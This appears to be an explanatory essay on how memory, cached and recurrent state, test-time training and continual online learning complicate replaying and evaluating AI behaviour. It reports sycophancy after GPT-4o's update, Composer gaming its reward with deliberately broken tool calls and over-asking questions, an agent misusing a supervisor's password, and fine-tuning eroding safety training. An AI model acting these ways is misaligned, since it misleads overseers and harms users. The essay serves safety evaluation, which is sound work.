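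Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected histories from 38 people who used a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then asked five models for personal advice with no history, with an invented conversation unrelated to the person, with the person's real conversation, or with a short memory profile of the person. A model judged how uncritically the advice took the user's side. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the invented conversation increased such agreement by 9 percent and the memory profile increased it by 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini also showed their largest increases with the profile. Llama 4 Scout's agreement increased by 15 percent with the invented conversation and 25 percent with the real one, but did not change significantly with the profile. Testing with only the invented conversations would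 have underestimated the profile's effect on Gemini and suggested an effect on Llama that was not found with the profile.

None of these three studies compares how a model behaves with a memory store from real use and with an invented store written to match it. Jain and colleagues used invented conversations, but did not intend them to imitate the participants.

In real use, a retrieved note may also have little effect. *MemUse* (2026) reports on 40 people who used an assistant for four months under seven memory conditions. The researchers found 72 moments where a user's message called for something from an earlier session. When asked directly about the remembered fact, the system answered correctly 78.8 percent of the time, but it used the fact in conversation only 7.9 percent of the time. Asking a model about its notes therefore doesn't measure how much the notes influence it.

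A company that holds real memory stores could run the missing comparison, with its users' consent, by freezing copies of them and giving a model the same requests with the copies and with invented stores. Outsiders can do a limited version of this with ChatGPT. A temporary chat can use the existing memory but never adds to it, so a volunteer could send the same request in 100 temporary chats and sample the model's behavior without changing the store. The chats would have to be close together in time, since the background process may rewrite the memory from one day to the next.

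## Hidden states that outlast the text, and weights that keep learning

Notes from a memory store reach the model as text, but a system can also retain past information in hidden states or weights. The network may keep hidden states computed from text that is no longer in the context window, or the provider may change the weights between conversations. Two calls with identical tokens can then have different behavior distributions, even on servers that do exactly the same arithmetic.

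### Cache entries that outlive their tokens

A server can rebuild a KV cache from the tokens only if it still has all the tokens that went into it. Because the cache grows with the text, researchers have developed cache eviction, which deletes some entries and lets the model continue with the rest. *vToken* (2026) describes several policies. A sliding window keeps only the most recent tokens. StreamingLLM also keeps the first few tokens, which tend to receive a lot of attention. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and can reportedly halve the cache with limited loss in prediction quality. According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), most systems that evict entries combine these three approaches.

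After the server evicts a token, the model divides its attention among the remaining tokens only, as *MomentKV* (2026) explains. If three earlier tokens would have received attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the server has evicted the first, the other two receive 0.6 and 0.4. The evicted token can still affect the output because the model computed some of the remaining cache entries while it could read that token.

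A network with two layers is enough to show this. Suppose that the tokens A, B and C have the values 8, 2 and 4, and that the server keeps two tokens at a time. Each layer replaces the number at a position with the average of that number and the one before it, if the one before is still available. When the model reads B, it can still see A, so the first layer gives B the value 5. Then C arrives and the server deletes A. The first layer gives C the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. The second layer averages the stored 5 and the new 3. A tester who sends only B and C gets a different result:

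| | B after layer 1 | C after layer 1 | C after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server keeps the cache | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Tester sends only B and C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

With one layer the results would agree, but each additional layer can carry information from one window further back. In a model with 32 layers and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, the output can depend on text up to 32 × 4,095, or about 131,000, tokens back. H2O has no such limit, because it may keep an entry from early in the text that reflects everything before it. Nardo's description of a model as a chain whose states are strings therefore applies only if the server computes each step from the tokens still in the window.

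Even with the full text, a tester has to delete the same entries at the same moments to reproduce the server's cache. *MomentKV* distinguishes evicting once, after the server has read the whole prompt, from evicting continuously while the model writes. With continuous eviction, tokens processed after a deletion never have access to the deleted entries. If the tester sends the same history in one piece and the server evicts only at the end, every token has access to all the earlier ones. The two caches could then hold entries for the same tokens but with different numbers. The survey also recommends deleting more entries in some layers than in others, so a token may be missing from one layer and present in another.

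Products that shorten the text itself don't have this problem. When Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary, or Anthropic's chat interface drops the oldest turns, the model computes its hidden states from the shorter text on the next call. A transcript doesn't show whether a provider's servers also evict cache entries.

### A running summary of the stream

Recurrent models keep a state of fixed size instead of a growing cache. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, write the general form as two operations:

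$$M_t = f(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(M_t, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the state after token $t$, $x_t$ is the token and $y_t$ is the output. The function $f$ mixes the new token into the old state, and $g$ computes the output from the updated state. State-space models such as Mamba-2 work similarly.

In the simplest example, the model multiplies the old state by 0.9 and adds a number for the new token. A token 30 steps back still has a weight of $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04, compared with 1 for the newest. A tester who supplied only the last 20 tokens would leave out $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent, of the total weight in the state. Supplying the last 100 tokens would leave out only about 0.003 percent, which would rarely matter.

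Real models don't have such a cutoff. The linear Transformer adds each token to its state without decay, so the first token counts as much as the last. Behrouz and colleagues point out that such a state eventually overflows, and that newer designs therefore include a forget gate, which calculates from the input how much of the state to erase. If a passage makes the gate keep 99.99 percent of the state at each step, a token 10,000 steps back still has a weight of 0.37. The tester would have to look at the gate's values on the history to know how much of it matters.

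Whether a hidden state interferes with replay depends on how a service uses the model. If the harness sends the whole conversation with every call and the state starts from the same values each time, the tokens determine the state, and replaying an exact copy of them works as it does for a transformer. If the service keeps the state and accepts only new text, the tester needs every earlier token in order, or a saved copy of the state, as well as the latest message. The state is usually easy to save because its size doesn't grow. A state of a million two-byte numbers takes up 2 megabytes however many tokens the model has read.

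A tester can also fabricate a history for a recurrent model by running it on invented text from the beginning. Writing numbers directly into the state is riskier, because the result may be a state that no text would produce.

### Parameters that change while the model reads

In test-time training, some of the model's own parameters change as it reads. The Titans design from Google Research combines attention over a limited window with a small additional network, which serves as a long-term memory. As the model reads, it updates this network more strongly after surprising input:

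$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \alpha_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$M_t$ now stands for the parameters of the memory network. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the network predicts what it should have stored for the new token, and its gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how to change the parameters to reduce it. $S_t$ carries over part of the previous surprise, so the network also stores information that comes just after a surprising moment. The model calculates the rates $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the input.

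A memory with one parameter $m$ shows how close this is to a recurrent state. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(m - x)^2$, so that the gradient is $m - x$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no carried-over surprise, the update is

$$m \leftarrow m - 0.1\,(m - x) = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,x$$

As in the recurrent example, each learning step multiplies the old contents by 0.9, so a token 30 steps back counts about 4 percent as much as the newest. Behrouz and colleagues describe their full method, which includes a separate decay term, as a generalization of the forget gates in recurrent models.

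A memory network that keeps learning can still be replayed exactly if it starts each stream with the same parameters, because the full stream then determines what it contains and the weights of the rest of the model never change. Without the full stream, a tester needs both $M_t$ and $S_t$, because a copy restored without the carried-over surprise would diverge from the original at the next token. Either way, the tester needs the exact update rule. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

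Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed transformers with the same window and handled streams of more than two million tokens. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes a later Google design called Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. The test model, HOPE, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, thought it was far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks.

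### Adapters and ordinary updates

A provider can also change the weights between conversations. The way that takes the fewest resources is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one customer or purpose, and leave the main model unchanged. In the common method, LoRA, the server replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with a rank of 8 together contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many.

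Google lets Vertex AI customers adapt Gemini models in this way. Test results for the standard Gemini model apply only approximately to an adapted version, since the added weights may change its behavior in any context. To replay a call, the tester has to load the adapter that was in use at the time, which is simple if the provider kept the file. Replay could become harder if adaptation moves to users' own devices, a setting that Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) study in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*. A laptop that keeps adapting its model to its owner might hold the only copy of those weights.

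Vendors also replace the main model from time to time. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle, in which a company trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys a model. The company may collect feedback from users, but the model doesn't change until the next version is ready.

A model can behave very differently under the same name after further training on feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Someone who replayed a conversation from those days on the restored GPT-4o would have been running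 the same text through different weights.

The effects of an update can also be hard to predict. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. A tester would probably not have thought to check for this.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has gone furthest in shortening this cycle. In September 2025, Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how it trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for suggesting nothing.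 If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 20 percent chance has −0.05. Training therefore pushes the model to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. The version Cursor released made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

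This training method requires on-policy data. Once Cursor has changed the weights, the old suggestions no longer show how the current model behaves, so the company releases the new version and collects its results. In 2025 this took one and a half to two hours per step.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs tests and deploys the new version if it finds no significant regression. The whole process takes about five hours.

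Each version of Composer is frozen while it serves users, so the argument for exact replay holds for that version. But frequent releases shorten the time a measurement stays current. If Cursor released a version every five hours for 30 days, Composer would go through 144 sets of weights. A project that lasted the whole month could contain replies by any of them, and nearly all of that history would be off-policy for the newest version.

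Jackson and colleagues also describe two unwanted behaviors Composer learned from live use. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer avoided bad rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This stopped when Cursor began counting those calls as failures. The reward also depended partly on Composer's edits, and because the model wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, because the share of replies with edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

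These habits are good evidence that a model's behavior can shift in use without anyone intending it. They also affect both quantities that a tester has to estimate. Given the same context, later versions of Composer would have asked a clarifying question more often, so contexts that included a question and the user's answer would also have become more common.

### What yesterday's weights can tell a tester

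Suppose a tester has an exact copy $c$ of the context in which an agent found its supervisor's password. Sampling from yesterday's weights $\theta_1$ measures $p_{\theta_1}(\text{misuse} \mid c)$, but users now face $p_{\theta_2}(\text{misuse} \mid c)$, where $\theta_2$ are today's weights. The context alone doesn't determine how much the two rates differ. If misuse depends on one token with a probability of 30 percent, and an update raises only that token's logit by 0.5, the rate becomes 41 percent.

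A provider that compares each new version only with the previous one can miss a slow change. In an invented example, each update lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 90 percent. With 1,000 test replies from each version, a difference of less than about 3 points is hard to distinguish from chance, so no single comparison would detect the decline. After 144 updates, the rate would have fallen by more than 14 points. Comparing each version with the originally tested model would probably reveal the decline after 30 or 40 updates.

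The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Total variation distance makes this precise. If the two versions' reply distributions after context $c$ are at most 0.02 apart, the probability of any kind of reply to $c$ differs between them by at most 2 percentage points. But the distance can be tiny after most contexts and large after a few. A provider can measure it only for the contexts it tries, so it would still need to test the rare, dangerous ones after each update.

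If a live system learns from its users, a tester's fabricated conversations could also become training data, and the model might learn to do well on the tests without becoming safer. With a model like Composer, testers can avoid this by using a separate copy of one version. A Titans-like model's normal behavior includes learning within a stream, so testers should leave that learning on and instead restore the memory after every sample, as one does with a sandbox.

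### Three kinds of state

For replay, the way a system learns matters less than whether someone can recover its state at a given moment. The cases fall into three groups:

| State | Examples | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputable from the full stream | A cache with evicted entries; a recurrent state or Titans memory that starts fresh with each stream | Every token from the start, in order, and the rule that updates or evicts |
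| Saved and reloadable | A customer's adapter; a stored recurrent state; an archived version of a model | The saved copy from that moment, and permission to load it |
| Mixed from many users and recorded nowhere | Weights that a provider overwrites with each round of live training | No replay is possible; testers can only sample the current version |

In theory, a provider could rebuild a lost version of a model by repeating its training. It would need the earlier weights, every conversation and reward in the original order, the random numbers, and servers that rounded the same way. Keeping the weights is much simpler. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so 144 versions would need 144 terabytes, a modest amount for a company that trains such models. But the company must decide to keep them before an incident, and an outside evaluator would need its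 permission to use the archived version.

If the company keeps only some versions, the evaluator can test the ones from before and after an incident. If both show the behavior at similar rates, that would suggest a similar rate during the incident. But behavior can change and change back, as it did when Composer acquired habits that Cursor then removed.

Archived versions help a tester study a model's past behavior, but testers usually want to know what a model will do after learning that hasn't happened yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a learning system through many sequences of invented experiences in a sandbox and testing the resulting versions, so that the tester fabricates the training as well as the context. They warn that this may face the same obstacles as forecasting other systems with feedback. The model's actions influence what users do next, and users' reactions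 change the model, so two versions that start almost the same could end up very different.

Simulating months of use would also be difficult. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents, argues that testers may be able to invent a memory as large as a real one, but not the long chains of cause and effect that build up over months. It also argues that the danger is much greater when updates have no limit and nobody can read them. A tester can read an unwanted note in a text file and delete it, but neither is straightforward when the change is spread through the weights.

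### Safety training that wears off

Most of the evidence on how further training affects safety comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers deliberately train a finished model on additional examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites work in which as few as ten harmful examples compromised a model's safety training. *SafeAnchor* (2026) gives a figure of 100 examples for undoing extensive safety training. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened models' safety behavior, though neither was designed to.

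*Unforgetten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety behavior during further training as forgetting. The same weights hold a model's skills and its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so training that improves one can disturb the other. *SafeAnchor* cites evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which may help explain why it is easy to undo. It also argues that the loss accumulates when a model adapts to one field after another, whereas most defenses protect a model during a single round of training.

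The decline may be abrupt. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes research on "safety basins", regions of weights within which a model stays safe. Safety collapses suddenly at the edge of a basin. A model that passed 50 tests in a row might therefore be close to the edge, and extrapolating linearly from its past results wouldn't predict the failure.

These findings don't carry over directly to a system like Composer. A hundred harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.005 percent of a batch of two billion tokens, and the other data would probably dilute their effect. Cursor also tests each version before release. An adapter for one user has much less protection, because 100 conversations could be most of its training data. An attacker could also supply harmful examples one at a time over several weeks. Each might look innocent on its own, whereas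 a service that accepts a whole training file can examine all the examples together.

Live use can also reward bad behavior when nobody intends an attack. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a simulated student's requests for homework that didn't look obviously AI-written. The Oxford initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses something. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so training on their satisfaction would gradually teach the model to give in. The GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can make a model too agreeable.

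### Will deployed models stay frozen?

Almost all deployed language models still have frozen weights. Transformer said this about the most advanced models in early 2026, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after deployment as a subject of research. They don't count new versions from the provider as such changes, so a product like Composer is a borderline case. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing what goes into the context. In that approach, the system learns by writing notes, and the tester can read everything it has learned.

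There are good reasons to expect deployed models to stay frozen. A provider can serve all its customers from one set of weights and process their requests in the same batches. Giving each customer a separate model would lose some of this efficiency, although small adapters reduce the loss. Changing the weights also makes existing KV caches useless, because they were computed with the old weights. Testing is an even stronger reason to keep models frozen, since an evaluation remains valid until the provider releases a new version.

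Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that notes and revised instructions are cheap, easy to inspect and reversible. Before a company lets a deployed model routinely change its weights, it needs ways to detect poisoned data, test for regressions and return to an earlier version. Some observers also doubt that AI needs this kind of learning to improve. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform society even without continual learning.

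Others argue that highly capable systems will need some form of lasting state. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called its absence a "huge huge problem", and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him. A human employee improves through months of practice and correction, while a frozen model may repeat a mistake its user has corrected many times. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* adds that language models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material in their context. It predicts that some of the necessary learning will require weight changes and warns that agents limited to text updates might be safer but lose out to agents without that limit.

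*Continual Learning Bench* offers some support. It tests models in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a body of code or an opponent's strategy. A system can discover this structure only if it retains information from one task to the next. The current systems tested often relied too heavily on their latest observations. The benchmark is evidence that lasting state would help, but not that the state has to be in the weights, because a better memory store might be enough.

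Forecasts differ on how soon the technical problems will be solved. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, which would undercut safety research that depends on frozen models. But Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less, and that systems with several learning parts become hard to control.

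The evidence so far favors a mix of frozen models and models that keep learning. Gradient Flow guesses that learning in the weights will begin in heavily used, high-value products with clear feedback, and coding assistants fit that description well. General chatbots get less reliable feedback, as the GPT-4o update showed, so they will probably stay frozen between releases for longer.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work, which could be harder to test than a single model updated every five hours. If 1,000 customers each had their own version and Cursor updated all of them every five hours, it would produce up to 144,000 sets of weights in a month, and testers could examine only a small sample.
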